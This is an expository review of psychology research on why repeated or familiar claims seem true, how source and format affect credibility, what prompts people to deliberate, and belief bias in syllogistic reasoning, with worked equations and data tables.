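*Dissociation of Processes in Belief* (1992), by Ian Begg, Ann Anas and Suzanne Farinacci, separates two effects of having met a claim before. Familiarity automatically makes the claim seem true, whoever made it. Remembering who made the claim is a more controlled process, and it makes the claim seem true if the source was reliable and false if it was not.

In four experiments, Begg and colleagues paired statements with credible or non-credible sources, then had people rate how true those statements and some new ones were. Remembering a credible source and finding the statement familiar both made it seem true. Remembering a non-credible source made the statement seem false, so any increase in belief had to come from familiarity. People still rated statements from non-credible sources as truer than new ones, unless the sources were especially memorable.

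Two equations describe the process. Let R be the probability that a person recollects the source of a statement and answers accordingly, and F the probability that someone who doesn't recollect it finds the statement familiar enough to call true.

P("true" | reliable source) = R + (1 − R)F
P("true" | unreliable source) = (1 − R)F

If people judge 65 per cent of statements from reliable sources to be true, and 35 per cent of those from unreliable sources, subtracting the second equation from the first gives R, which can then be used to calculate F.

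R = 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30
F = 0.35 / (1 − 0.30) = 0.50

In this example, people recollect the source 30 per cent of the time. When they don't, they call half the statements true, whatever the source.

The equations assume that recollection and familiarity are independent, meaning that a statement is just as likely to feel familiar whether or not the person recollects its source. That may be false, because someone who paid close attention to a statement might remember both the statement and its source better. If so, the calculation would still give the right R, but F would describe only the statements whose sources people had forgotten, and would understate familiarity overall. Begg and colleagues did have evidence for independence. When they made it harder for people to control their judgments, recollection had less influence but familiarity had as much as before.

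The equations also use the same R for reliable and unreliable sources. If people remember reliable sources better, each kind needs its own R, which leaves three unknowns and only two equations. Nadarevic and Bell found that people remembered "true" and "false" badges about equally well, which gives some support to using a single R.

The model shows when discrediting a claim can backfire. If people call a new statement true with probability N, they will believe a discredited one more often than a new one whenever

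(1 − R)F > N, or R < 1 − N/F.

With F at 0.50 and N at 0.30, the threshold for R is 0.40. At R = 0.30, people call 35 per cent of discredited statements true, compared with 30 per cent of new ones. If a memorable source raises R to 0.50, the figure for discredited statements falls to 25 per cent. If people later forget most of the sources but the statements stay familiar, so that R is 0.10, the figure rises to 45 per cent. Someone who warns the public about a rumour therefore needs people to remember the warning for as long as the rumour stays familiar.

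Unkelbach and Stahl (2009), in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect*, kept the distinction between controlled recollection and automatic fluency in a more comprehensive model. This distinction helps explain why repeated advertising works. Bell and colleagues point out that repetition makes advertisers' claims more believable even though advertisers aim to persuade rather than inform impartially. People may distrust advertisements in general but fail to recollect, when a claim comes to mind, that it came from one.

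### Whether knowing better protects people

In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that repetition made people more likely to accept statements that contradicted what they knew, such as the claim that the short, pleated skirt worn by Scots is called a sari. Psychologists had long assumed that repetition influences people only when they don't know the answer.

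Fazio and colleagues proposed two models of how this might happen, which Schmidt and Heck (2024), in *New Preprint on Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, have since analysed. In one model, people search their knowledge first and rely on fluency only if the search fails. In the other, people may answer "true" because a statement feels fluent and never consult what they know. Let K be the probability of retrieving the relevant knowledge, E the probability of relying on ease, and G the probability of guessing "true". For a false statement,

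Knowledge first: P("true") = (1 − K) × [E + (1 − E)G]
Ease first: P("true") = E + (1 − E)(1 − K)G

If G is 0.5 and repetition raises E from 0.2 to 0.4, the two models make the same predictions for falsehoods that nobody can check (K = 0) but different predictions for those that people can nearly always recognise (K = 0.9).

| False statements called true | New | Repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (both models) | 60% | 70% |
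| Well known (knowledge first) | 6% | 7% |
| Well known (ease first) | 24% | 43% |

Well-known falsehoods are therefore a good test of repetition's effect, unlike well-known truths. People call nearly all of those true even without repetition, so repetition can't raise the figure much.

The ease-first model fitted Fazio and colleagues' data better, but not everyone knew that their "known" falsehoods were false. In one experiment, a statement counted as known if 60 per cent of people in earlier testing had got it right. Repetition raises belief less when the falsehoods are blatant, as the knowledge-first model predicts. Ye and colleagues report that repetition does not reliably raise belief in extremely implausible statements, though Udry and Barber's review includes cases where it raises belief in implausible ones. Schmidt and Heck add that each model relies on auxiliary assumptions, so a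 model may fit poorly because those assumptions are wrong, even if it has the order of the two processes right.

Both sets of results make sense if knowledge protects people only when it comes to mind. The word "sari" in the false claim about Scottish dress makes readers think of saris. Someone who could easily answer "What do Scots call the short, pleated skirt they wear?" might still not think of the word "kilt" while reading the claim. Readers don't need to recall a missing word to reject a claim that saris are made of molten lead.

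### Checking claims while reading

When the relevant knowledge is easy to retrieve, people seem to check claims against it even if they have no reason to. Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008), in *You don’t have to believe everything you read*, showed this with a spelling task. German-speaking students saw three-word sentences one word at a time and had to say whether a particular word was spelled correctly. In the trials that mattered, the word to judge was the last one, which completed a sentence nearly everyone knew to be true or false. "Mountains are edible" would be a false one.

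The truth of the sentence was irrelevant to the task. But if students automatically rejected false sentences, a tendency to answer "no" should have slowed their "yes" responses to correctly spelled words. This resembles the Stroop task, in which people struggle to name the ink colour when the word "red" is printed in blue. The researchers showed each word for 750 milliseconds in one experiment with 32 students, and for 300 or 600 milliseconds in another with 37 students. The table gives average response times in milliseconds.

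| | Word correct, answer "yes" | Word misspelled, answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Slower presentation, true sentence | 744 | 682 |
| Slower presentation, false sentence | 893 | 729 |
| Faster presentation, true sentence | 697 | 758 |
| Faster presentation, false sentence | 912 | 790 |

False sentences slowed both answers, perhaps because their last words were surprising. But they slowed "yes" much more than "no" (by 149 milliseconds against 46 in the first experiment, and 215 against 32 in the second), which surprise alone would not explain. The researchers had also matched the true and false sentences for how strongly their words were associated, so the words in the true sentences did not simply go together better.

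With faster presentation, the reverse effect also appeared. Students who had just read a true sentence were slower to answer "no" than "yes". They seem to have accepted true sentences as automatically as they rejected false ones.

These results are a problem for the Spinozan view that rejection takes effort. In two other experiments, Richter and colleagues found that people with relevant beliefs could reject false claims even under cognitive load. People had no such beliefs about Gilbert's Hopi sentences. But students in the spelling experiments could have briefly accepted a claim before rejecting it, since they took most of a second to respond. The task may also have encouraged checking, because it required a yes-or-no judgment about every sentence.

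Automatic checking has limits. In *Discrepancy detection and vulnerability to misleading postevent information*, a study of eyewitness memory, Tousignant, Hall and Loftus (1986) showed students slides of a thief stealing a woman's wallet, then had them read an account of the scene. Some students read an account containing errors, such as a restaurant sign where the slides had shown a tavern sign. These students later got 44 per cent of questions about such details wrong, compared with 29 per cent for students who had read an accurate but vaguer account.

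People who read slowly were less influenced by the errors. Since careful people might read more slowly anyway, the researchers also told some students to read slowly and others to read quickly. Those told to read slowly noticed more discrepancies and were less misled. Readers may need no extra time to reject the idea that mountains are edible, but remembering a sign they saw for four seconds is much harder.

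### Who is making the claim

People rely more on the source of a claim when they can't judge its content. In *When Does Source Information Help?* (2020), 102 undergraduates read true, false and uncertain statements from sources that varied in competence. They were more likely to call a statement true when its source was more competent, but the source mattered much more for uncertain statements than for clearly true or false ones.

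The format of a claim can similarly affect how credible it seems. In *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), 405 people in Poland read the same four health texts, presented as an online article, a conversation with ChatGPT or a forum post. Two texts were false, including one that promoted urine therapy. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the credibility of the false texts at an average of 2.17 as articles, 2.56 as chatbot answers and 2.83 as forum posts. The format made no significant difference for the true texts.

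Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero suggest that conversational text is easy to read and seems competent. They may be right, but the formats also differed in other ways. The forum post carried a username that suggested expertise in health, and the article had a photograph and sharing buttons. The study used only two false texts, so the result may also depend on their topics.

People in this study also found unfamiliar claims less credible, though the correlation was weak (r = −0.12). This fits the research on repetition, but familiarity may not be the cause. For example, someone who knows a lot about medicine would find a false medical claim both unfamiliar and wrong.

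### When the cues can be trusted

Familiarity is useful evidence that a claim is true when true claims reach people more often than false ones. Suppose a person has probability t of having heard a true claim on some subject, and probability f of having heard a false one. By Bayes's rule, finding the claim familiar should multiply the odds that it is true by t/f. If the odds start even and the person is twice as likely to have heard a true claim as a false one, a familiar claim has a two-in-three chance of being true.

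In most experiments on repetition, the ratio t/f is 1, because the experimenters repeat true and false statements equally often. Familiarity therefore carries no information about whether a statement is true, and any rise in belief due to repetition is a mistake. An advertiser or propagandist who pays to spread false claims can push the ratio below 1, and then people should trust familiar claims less than new ones. Hearing the same broadcast ten times should count for little more than hearing it once, though each repetition may make the claim feel more familiar.

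The ease of processing a claim helps people judge its truth when that ease comes from the claim's fit with accurate knowledge, but misleads them when it comes from something irrelevant, such as the colour of the ink. A source is a good guide if it is honest and knows the subject, but people may wrongly infer from a username that its owner has medical training.

Prior knowledge is usually a better guide to truth than familiarity or fluency, but people automatically check a claim against their beliefs, which may be wrong. Richter and colleagues chose sentences on which belief and fact agreed, so the claims that clashed with people's beliefs were also false. A person who wrongly believes that antibiotics kill viruses could just as quickly reject the correct statement that they do not.

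## What makes a person stop and deliberate

People let most of their first judgments stand. A reader who finds a claim familiar and plausible usually reads on, and someone who thinks the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 10 cents usually writes that down. A few of the exceptions are easy to explain. People have to work out an answer when intuition provides none, and they may reconsider when they are surprised. In De Neys's example, an office worker assumes that a new colleague called Sue is a woman until somebody says that Sue is a man. It is harder to explain why people ever question an answer that came to mind at once and that nobody has challenged.

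### The switch problem

According to traditional dual-process theories, only deliberation can produce the right answer to a problem that has a tempting wrong one. De Neys calls this assumption exclusivity, and argues that it prevents the theories from explaining how people switch from intuition to deliberation. If only algebra can reveal that the ball in the bat-and-ball problem costs 5 cents, people who haven't done the algebra have nothing to compare with their intuitive answer of 10 cents, and so no reason to start deliberating. De Neys considers five ways around this problem and rejects them all.

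Conflict between intuition and deliberation can't explain why people start deliberating, although the usual account is that they monitor their intuitions and deliberate when they detect such a conflict. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The intuitive answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. Nothing conflicts with that answer until the person works out that the ball costs 5 cents, and by then they are already deliberating.

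Kahneman, and De Neys himself in 2008, suggested that people check their intuitions with low-effort deliberation, and think harder if they find a conflict. But in the bat-and-ball problem, this check can find a conflict with the intuitive answer of 10 cents only if it produces the correct answer of 5 cents. If low-effort deliberation could do that, nearly everyone should solve the problem.

Other theorists propose that a third, automatic system compares the intuitive answer with the deliberate one. The person would still have to deliberate first, or the system would have no deliberate answer to compare.

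In Sloman's parallel model, people deliberate from the start, so nothing has to trigger deliberation. But they would then make an effort even to find half of $100. A defender of the model could say that people stop deliberating when they don't need to, but would then have to explain how they know when to start again.

The remaining possibility is that people deliberate only when they have no intuition or when someone tells them to. De Neys accepts that this view is coherent. It fits the people who answer 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem, but it doesn't explain why others correct themselves without help.

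He concludes that intuition must prompt deliberation, and that it can do so reliably only if it sometimes produces the better answer as well as the tempting one. Two-response studies make this plausible, since many people who end up with the right answer gave it the first time. The argument does not entirely rule out other signals. A person might think again because their only intuition is weak, or because a question resembles a riddle that once fooled them. Neither signal would help much when a question seems straightforward and the wrong answer is compelling.

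### The feeling of rightness

The psychologist Valerie Thompson, who had pointed out the switch problem in 2009, proposed that people decide whether to think further based on how right their first answer feels. Ackerman and Thompson (2017) call this the feeling of rightness and distinguish it from final confidence, which is how likely people think their final answer is to be correct.

*Intuition, Reason, and Metacognition* (Thompson, Prowse Turner and Pennycook, 2011) tested the idea with the first two-response experiments. People gave an answer, rated how right it felt, and then gave a second answer. Each of the four experiments used a different task.

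| Task | Participants |
|---|---|
| Arguments of the form "if p, then q" | 60 |
| A version of these with three terms | 48 |
| Problems that set a description of a person against statistics about a group | 128 |
| Syllogisms | 64 |

On all four tasks, when an answer felt less right, people spent longer rethinking it and were more likely to change it.

Answers feel right largely because they come easily. In *The role of answer fluency and perceptual fluency* (2013), the faster people gave their first answers, the more right those answers felt, both for conditional arguments and for problems involving statistics. The feeling seems to depend on how long people take to think of an answer, not to give it. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* offers two explanations. People may notice how quickly an answer came and infer that it was easy,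 or they may sense the ease directly, in which case speed is only a by-product. Either would help explain why tempting errors so often survive. According to *Feelings of error in reasoning* (2014), a biased answer that comes easily may feel so right that people see no need to analyse it.

These experiments measured the feeling of rightness but didn't manipulate it, so they can't show that a weak feeling causes people to deliberate. A difficult problem could both make the first answer feel doubtful and take longer to think through. The theory also needs to explain why some wrong answers feel less right than others. If a person has no inkling of the correct answer, it isn't obvious why the wrong one would come to mind less easily.

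### Signs of conflict behind wrong answers

Experimenters look for such an inkling by comparing trick questions with control problems, in which the tempting answer is right. In the marble gamble, they can put 11 red marbles in the large tray instead of 9, so that it has both more red marbles and better odds than the small tray, at 11 per cent against 10. If people who choose the large tray notice only the number of red marbles, they should treat the two versions alike.

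Many people don't stop to deliberate. According to De Neys's review, people who give the tempting answer typically take longer and feel less confident when that answer conflicts with a logical or statistical principle. The difference remains under time pressure and cognitive load, which suggests that it doesn't depend on deliberation. De Neys also cites studies by Travers, Rolison and Feeney and by Mata and colleagues that did not find this sensitivity to conflict.

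Much of the evidence comes from problems like this one, which *What makes us think?* (Pennycook, Fugelsang and Koehler, 2015) quotes from earlier research. A study tested 995 nurses and 5 doctors. Paul, a participant chosen at random, is 34, lives in a beautiful home in a posh suburb and invests a lot of time in his career. Is he more likely to be a nurse or a doctor? Most people say he is a doctor. Nurses outnumber doctors 199 to 1, so that answer is right only if the description is more than 199 times as likely to fit a doctor as a nurse.

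Pennycook and colleagues shortened these problems so that they could time the answers more precisely. They gave 62 Canadian undergraduates the sizes of two groups, such as nannies and politicians, and a single trait, such as "kind". On half of the 132 items, the conflict items, the trait suggested the smaller group. Students chose the larger group on 44 per cent of these. They took an average of 0.70 seconds to answer control items. On conflict items, they took 1.10 seconds when they chose the smaller group, which fit the stereotype, and 1.26 seconds when they chose the larger one.

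The averages hide large differences between people. Of the 58 students who gave both kinds of answer, 10 (17 per cent) were no slower when they followed the stereotype on a conflict item than on a control item. These students chose the larger group on only 6 per cent of conflict items, compared with 49 per cent for everyone else. They made mistakes on control items about as rarely, so the group sizes seem not to have influenced them. Another 14 students slowed down by a tenth of a second or less. Pennycook and colleagues also cite an experiment with marble problems in which 44 per cent of people were no less confident when they gave the tempting answer to a conflict problem. Most people who give a biased answer seem to register that something is wrong, but a substantial minority do not.

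The slowing is weaker evidence that people deliberated. Pennycook and colleagues treat the extra 0.4 seconds as deliberation, but two competing intuitions could produce the same delay. In diffusion models of truth judgments, a person with mixed evidence takes longer to reach the threshold for either answer, without any change in the kind of thinking.

### De Neys's model of uncertainty

De Neys's own solution to the switch problem starts with competing intuitions. Each intuition has a strength between 0 and 1, which can rise, peak and fade during a single attempt at a problem. Strength depends mainly on practice. People learn fractions at school, and after enough exercises they may see without effort that 1 in 10 is more than 9 in 100. Because people differ in what they have practised and how much, the same problem can produce a strong statistical intuition in one person and a weak one in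 another.

A person's uncertainty, U, depends on how close the two strongest intuitions are:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Here I₁ and I₂ are the strengths of the two intuitions. People register this uncertainty automatically and begin to deliberate when it exceeds a threshold. The table shows some cases with a threshold of 0.7.

| Situation | I₁ | I₂ | U | Does the person deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
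| One intuition dominates | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | No |
| The two are close | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 | Yes |
| The person has suppressed the weaker one | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | No longer |
| One strong intuition, no rival | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 | No |
| One weak intuition, no rival | 0.2 | 0 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Two strong, equal intuitions | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | Yes |
| No intuition | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Once people start deliberating, they may suppress one of the intuitions, look for an argument for one of them, or follow a procedure that produces a new answer. For instance, to multiply 220 by 30, they can multiply 22 by 3 and add two zeros. Each of these changes the strengths of their intuitions and therefore U. They stop when U falls below the threshold, as in the third row of the table, where suppressing the weaker intuition reduces U from 0.9 to 0.6.

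Deliberation can also raise uncertainty (U). Suppose a person's tempting intuition has a strength of 0.7 and the correct one 0.5, so U is 0.8. They look for a reason to believe the tempting answer and find none, so that intuition weakens to 0.6. U rises to 0.9, and they have more reason to keep thinking.

The model can explain why people who give a wrong answer often feel less confident in it but still don't correct it. In the first row of the table, the weaker intuition raises U to 0.5. On a control problem, where both intuitions support the same answer, U would be 0.2 if each had a strength of 0.8. The person is therefore less sure than on the control problem, but not unsure enough to deliberate, so any extra time they take must come from the competition between the intuitions. Someone who did deliberate and still gave the wrong answer must have crossed the threshold and ended up defending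 their first answer.

The last two rows of the table show a weakness in the formula. It gives the same maximum uncertainty to someone torn between two compelling answers and someone with no idea. It also gives that maximum to two very faint intuitions of equal strength, which hardly seem worth the effort of resolving. De Neys suggests multiplying by both strengths:

U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂

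Two intuitions of 0.9 then give a U of 0.81, and two of 0.1 give 0.01. But this version would make U zero whenever either intuition is missing, so people would never deliberate about a completely unfamiliar problem or question a weak intuition with no competing one. De Neys presents both formulas as provisional.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can measure the strength of an intuition directly. If researchers infer from a person's deliberation that two intuitions were close in strength, no result can count against the model. To test it, they need to change the strengths themselves. *Increasing conflict between intuitions triggers deliberation* did this with 263 people, using descriptions that suggested either one group or two, and varying which group the statistics favoured. With more conflict, people took longer, were less confident, and gave more weight to the statistics in their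 estimates. The model predicts all three results. The shift in the estimates is particularly useful, because slower answers alone could reflect hesitation.

### The three-stage model

Pennycook and colleagues had already proposed a three-stage model in which conflict between intuitions prompts deliberation. In the first stage, a problem brings one or more intuitions to mind, some faster than others. In the second, the person accepts the fastest intuition after a cursory look unless they detect a conflict. If they detect one, they deliberate in the third stage. They may rationalise, looking for reasons to keep the first answer and hardly considering the other, or decouple, suppressing the first answer and choosing or constructing another.

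People may therefore give a biased answer because they miss the conflict, or they may notice it and then argue themselves back to their first answer. Pennycook and colleagues tested whether the two stages are separate by making the statistics less extreme. They gave 30 students splits such as 995 to 5 and another 30 students splits such as 700 to 300.

| Extra time compared with control items | Split of about 995 to 5 | Split of about 700 to 300 |
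|---|---|---|
| Answers that followed the stereotype | 0.60 seconds | 0.12 seconds |
| Answers that followed the numbers | 0.72 seconds | 0.69 seconds |

With the milder split, students who followed the stereotype slowed down much less, but those who followed the numbers slowed down about as much as before. Pennycook and colleagues infer that milder statistics make conflict harder to detect, while overriding a stereotype takes the same effort either way. At 700 to 300, though, the stereotyped answer is correct even if a trait is only about two and a half times as common in the smaller group, so students who gave that answer quickly may have been reasoning well.

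De Neys's model explains the first row of the table without a separate detector, since a milder split should produce a weaker statistical intuition and so less uncertainty. The models differ over the 10 students who never slowed down. Pennycook and colleagues hold that a person can have both intuitions and still miss the conflict, whereas in De Neys's model such a person's statistical intuition must be faint or absent. Response times alone can't show which account is right. De Neys's model explains why people stop deliberating, which the three-stage model leaves open, but it explains less about whether they will rationalise or change their minds.

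### Objections and replies

De Neys's article appeared with 34 commentaries and his reply to them. Stanovich and Toplak objected that they had abandoned exclusivity as early as 2000. The date puzzled De Neys because Stanovich and Evans were still citing the effects of cognitive load in 2013 as evidence that correct answers require deliberation, but he agreed that both had since abandoned exclusivity. Fewer people therefore dispute his case against the older theories than it might seem, and much of the remaining disagreement is about what the signal to deliberate consists of.

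Low, Butterfill and Michael suggested that people deliberate when processing feels difficult, which would not require a second intuition. De Neys replied that the theory must still explain what makes processing difficult when nothing outside the person has changed. He attributes the difficulty to a rival intuitive answer. His reply is persuasive for problems such as the marble gamble, where the wrong answer comes to mind easily, but less so for long or obscure questions, which are hard to process whether or not a rival answer exists.

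Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek asked what supposedly logical intuitions are based on. People might be responding to a superficial feature that happens to accompany valid arguments, such as repeated words. De Neys thinks this is unlikely across so many kinds of problem. He expects practice to give intuitions at least some connection to the principle involved, but regards the question as open. His model would work with either kind of intuition, but if people rely on superficial features, they will fail to notice conflicts where those features are missing.

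Feiman (2023), in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, argued that experiments in which one process interferes with another reveal little about how the disrupted process works on its own. For example, the slower answers about nannies and politicians show that the numbers interfered with the stereotype, but not how people would use the numbers without a stereotype. De Neys replied that his model also covers problems that produce one intuition, several or none, but he admitted that researchers have hardly tested such cases. Feiman's criticism of the existing evidence therefore still holds.

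Lee and Morewedge raised a possible counterexample from their research on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just seen. Having people consider a wider range of values made them more uncertain but did not make their estimates more accurate. De Neys replied that people might have deliberated but used the time to justify their first estimate. That is possible, but it means that a lack of improvement in accuracy can't be evidence against the model, which makes tests of response time more important.

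In response to several other criticisms, De Neys accepted that the model has gaps to fill. It doesn't yet account for the effect of an instruction to think carefully, which might lower the threshold. People who enjoy thinking may also have a lower threshold. And since nobody can deliberate forever, people must sometimes give up while they are still uncertain, perhaps to do something more worthwhile.

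### Whether doubt has to hurt

Newman and Thompson argued that the signal to deliberate is emotional, and that feeling right, feeling wrong and feeling that one has made an error are different signals. De Neys agrees that people consciously feel uncertain, often without knowing why, but sees no need for an emotion or for several kinds of signal. For example, a person may be sure that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without remembering what is. In his model, "Sydney" is a weak intuition, which leaves uncertainty (U) high and prompts the person to think. He says he would change his view if different feelings turned out to have different effects on deliberation.

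In *Reconceptualizing Metacognitive Experience in Dual‐Process Reasoning* (2025), Cortial, Prado and Caparos argued that existing theories treat feelings of rightness, error or uncertainty as if they had no emotional component, when they are partly emotional. In their view, a failing intuition produces doubt, an unpleasant state related to confusion and anxiety, and people deliberate to escape it.

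*Why thinking hard feels bad* (Petrova, 2026) describes two experiments that used syllogisms such as "all primates have legs, humans have legs, therefore humans are primates", whose conclusion is true but doesn't follow from the premises. In the first experiment, people had ten seconds to judge each argument, then rated how blocked and confused they felt and how unpleasant they found thinking about it. They felt more doubt when logic conflicted with belief.

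The second experiment used the two-response design. People had three seconds to give a first answer, then rated their doubt and how calm or restless they felt. Those who felt more doubt took longer over the second answer, changed it more often, and were more likely to say that they had reflected. People with mild doubt tended to think briefly and keep their first answer, which the researchers interpret as rationalisation. People with intense doubt were much more likely to abandon it. If this pattern holds up, the intensity of doubt could be used to predict which form deliberation will take. Neither De Neys nor Pennycook and colleagues provide a way to do this.

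The experiments don't show that the unpleasantness of doubt is what makes people deliberate. Being blocked or confused is as much a judgment about one's progress as an emotion, so a high doubt score might reflect the same uncertainty that De Neys's model describes. Asking people to rate their doubt before they gave their second answer could also have prompted them to reconsider. To separate the two explanations, experimenters would have to change how unpleasant doubt feels while keeping people equally uncertain, and see whether the amount of deliberation changes.

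## What deliberation does to the first answer

A person who stops to think may replace their first answer, keep it, or find bad reasons to feel more certain of it. Psychologists have studied this closely using logical arguments, because they can say which answer is right.

### Four uses of deliberation

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave people a short passage about police dogs that contained this argument:

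No highly trained dogs are vicious.
Some police dogs are vicious.
Therefore, some highly trained dogs are not police dogs.

The conclusion is true, since guide dogs are highly trained, but it does not follow from the premises. Both premises could be true even if every highly trained dog were a police dog, as long as some other police dogs were vicious.

Someone who wants to accept the argument because its conclusion is true can suppress that intuition by deliberating. They can also suppose that the premises are true without believing them, even if they once met a vicious dog that was highly trained. Evans and Stanovich call this cognitive decoupling. The person can also work out an answer by following a procedure, such as drawing a circle for each group of dogs and looking for an arrangement that makes the premises true and the conclusion false. This takes effort because, as in long multiplication,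 they have to remember the result of each step while carrying out the next.

People can also use deliberation to justify their first answer. Someone who rationalises might think of guide dogs and sheepdogs and feel that these examples show the argument is valid, although they show only that its conclusion is true.

People can combine these uses of deliberation, as De Neys points out, and they can carry out any of them badly. In one of the 1983 experiments, six people accepted an invalid argument with an unbelievable conclusion. When they explained their reasoning, all six mentioned both premises and nothing irrelevant. They had apparently set their beliefs aside and then made a logical mistake.

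### Belief against logic

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The argument about dogs is a syllogism, which draws a conclusion about two groups from two premises that link each group to a third. A different conclusion does follow from its premises, that some police dogs are not highly trained. A separate group of people found this hard to believe, rating its believability 2.75 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.44 for the conclusion that doesn't follow.

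Reversing conclusions this way let Evans and colleagues vary validity and believability separately. They told people to assume everything in the passage was true and to say whether the conclusion followed. The table shows how often people said it did.

| Argument | Experiment 1 (24 people) | Experiment 2 (64 people) | Experiment 3 (32 people) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% | 89% |
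| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% | 56% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% | 71% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% | 10% |

Psychologists summarise such results with three indices, given here in percentage points. The logic index is how much more often people accept valid arguments than invalid ones, and the belief index is how much more often they accept believable conclusions than unbelievable ones. The interaction index is how much more validity affects acceptance when the conclusion is unbelievable than when it is believable.

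Logic = (89 + 56)/2 − (71 + 10)/2 = 32
Belief = (89 + 71)/2 − (56 + 10)/2 = 47
Interaction = (56 − 10) − (89 − 71) = 28

People were therefore sensitive to logic, but believability affected their answers more. Belief bias was about as strong when people saw only the premises, without the surrounding passage, so they had not just lost track of the argument. The bias also persisted in the third experiment, where the instructions stressed that people should say "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage.

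*Necessity, possibility and belief*, a later paper, compared believable and unbelievable conclusions with neutral ones in three experiments. Its abstract reports a marked tendency to reject unbelievable conclusions and some tendency to accept believable ones. Much of belief bias may therefore come from people refusing to accept that an unbelievable conclusion follows from premises they have agreed to suppose.

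### What people say while they reason

Evans and colleagues also had most participants explain their answers or think aloud. When a valid argument had an unbelievable conclusion, 68 per cent of those who accepted it mentioned both premises, compared with 19 per cent of those who rejected it. Those who rejected it were more likely to bring up irrelevant information (63 per cent against 26).

The researchers also noted the order in which people who thought aloud mentioned things. The table shows how often people's answers followed belief instead of logic.

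| What people mentioned | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conclusion | 70% | 73% |
| The conclusion, then a premise | 48% | 78% |
| A premise, then the conclusion | 30% | 54% |

Careful attention to an argument evidently reduces the influence of belief without removing it. Only about a quarter of answers came from people who worked forward from the premises. These people showed less belief bias than the others but still accepted more than half of the invalid arguments for believable conclusions.

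The irrelevant remarks are ambiguous, although they look like rationalisation. A person who mentions guide dogs may have accepted the argument because of them, or may have thought of them only afterwards to justify accepting it. The researchers concluded that people's explanations partly reveal their reasoning and partly rationalise it.

### Worse reasoning or a lower standard

The interaction has attracted more theories than the bias itself because it seems to show that people reason better about conclusions they disbelieve. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues discuss two main explanations in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. One is selective scrutiny, in which people accept believable conclusions uncritically and check the logic only of unbelievable ones. The other is that people misunderstand logical necessity, and think they can go by belief when the premises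 allow a conclusion but don't guarantee it.

The 1983 experiments gave little support to selective scrutiny. People who started with the conclusion went on to consider the premises for 31 per cent of unbelievable conclusions and 27 per cent of believable ones, a difference too small to explain the interaction.

Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that there might be nothing to explain. They used signal detection theory, which assumes that people accept an argument if it seems stronger than some threshold. The theory distinguishes discrimination, which is how much stronger valid arguments seem than invalid ones, from response bias, which is where a person sets the threshold.

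Suppose the strengths of valid and invalid arguments follow bell curves of the same width, and valid arguments are one standard deviation stronger on average. Moving the threshold for accepting an argument changes the gap between the acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments, even though people still discriminate between the two equally well.

| Threshold | Valid accepted | Invalid accepted | Gap |
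|---|---|---|---|
| Low (believable conclusions) | 95% | 74% | 21 points |
| High (unbelievable conclusions) | 69% | 31% | 38 points |

A person who simply demanded more of unbelievable conclusions would therefore produce an interaction of 17 points without reasoning any better about them.

To measure discrimination separately from the threshold, researchers convert each acceptance rate into standard deviations on a bell curve, written z, and subtract. For the average rates from 1983, this gives

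Believable: z(0.89) − z(0.71) = 1.23 − 0.55 = 0.68
Unbelievable: z(0.56) − z(0.10) = 0.15 + 1.28 = 1.43

By this measure, people were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable. A shift in their threshold for accepting an argument could explain the whole difference only if strength varied about 1.7 times as much among valid arguments as among invalid ones.

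*Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) tested both possibilities with 22 studies in which 993 people rated their confidence in each answer. Strength varied only 1.06 to 1.09 times as much among valid arguments as among invalid ones, so the simple calculation above is reasonable. But discrimination was nearly the same for believable conclusions (0.62) and unbelievable ones (0.67), so the large difference found in 1983 does not hold in general. The early figures are a weaker guide than the later studies because they pool people who gave only one or two answers of each kind, and they come from experiments that used very few forms of argument.

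Believability may still affect how well some people reason. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, an earlier study by Trippas and others found that believability influenced accuracy among more able people, with complex syllogisms and with unlimited time. Selective scrutiny would be most likely to succeed under these conditions, since a person has to be able to find the flaw they are looking for.

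Klauer and Kellen replied to Dube and colleagues that equal discrimination does not prove that belief affects only the threshold. A believable conclusion might make both valid and invalid arguments seem stronger, which would produce the same acceptance rates as a lower threshold. People would then be misjudging the arguments rather than accepting them too readily.

Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate the two explanations by giving 40 students only believable conclusions and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They expected each group to set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw. If believability made arguments seem stronger, the group with believable conclusions would raise its threshold, and belief bias would disappear. The bias was about as large as when students saw both kinds, which the researchers took as evidence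 for response bias. But all the students had first practised on abstract arguments, and if they set their thresholds from those, both explanations predict the same result.

### How much difference time makes

Belief bias grows when people have less time, as it should if deliberation limits the influence of belief. But time limits have less consistent effects on how well people tell valid from invalid arguments. The meta-analysis by Trippas and colleagues includes two pairs of studies with and without a 10-second limit. In one pair, people without a limit probably discriminated better when conclusions were unbelievable (a probability of 0.93), while people with the limit almost certainly did not (0.04). This suggests that people use extra time to look for flaws in conclusions they find unbelievable. In the other pair, the probabilities were 0.19 without a limit and 0.47 with one, so the pattern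 did not repeat.

People can also follow a rule quickly. The students who judged whether a kind person was a nanny or a politician averaged only 1.26 seconds when they chose the larger group. Speed alone therefore can't show that an answer came from belief or stereotype.

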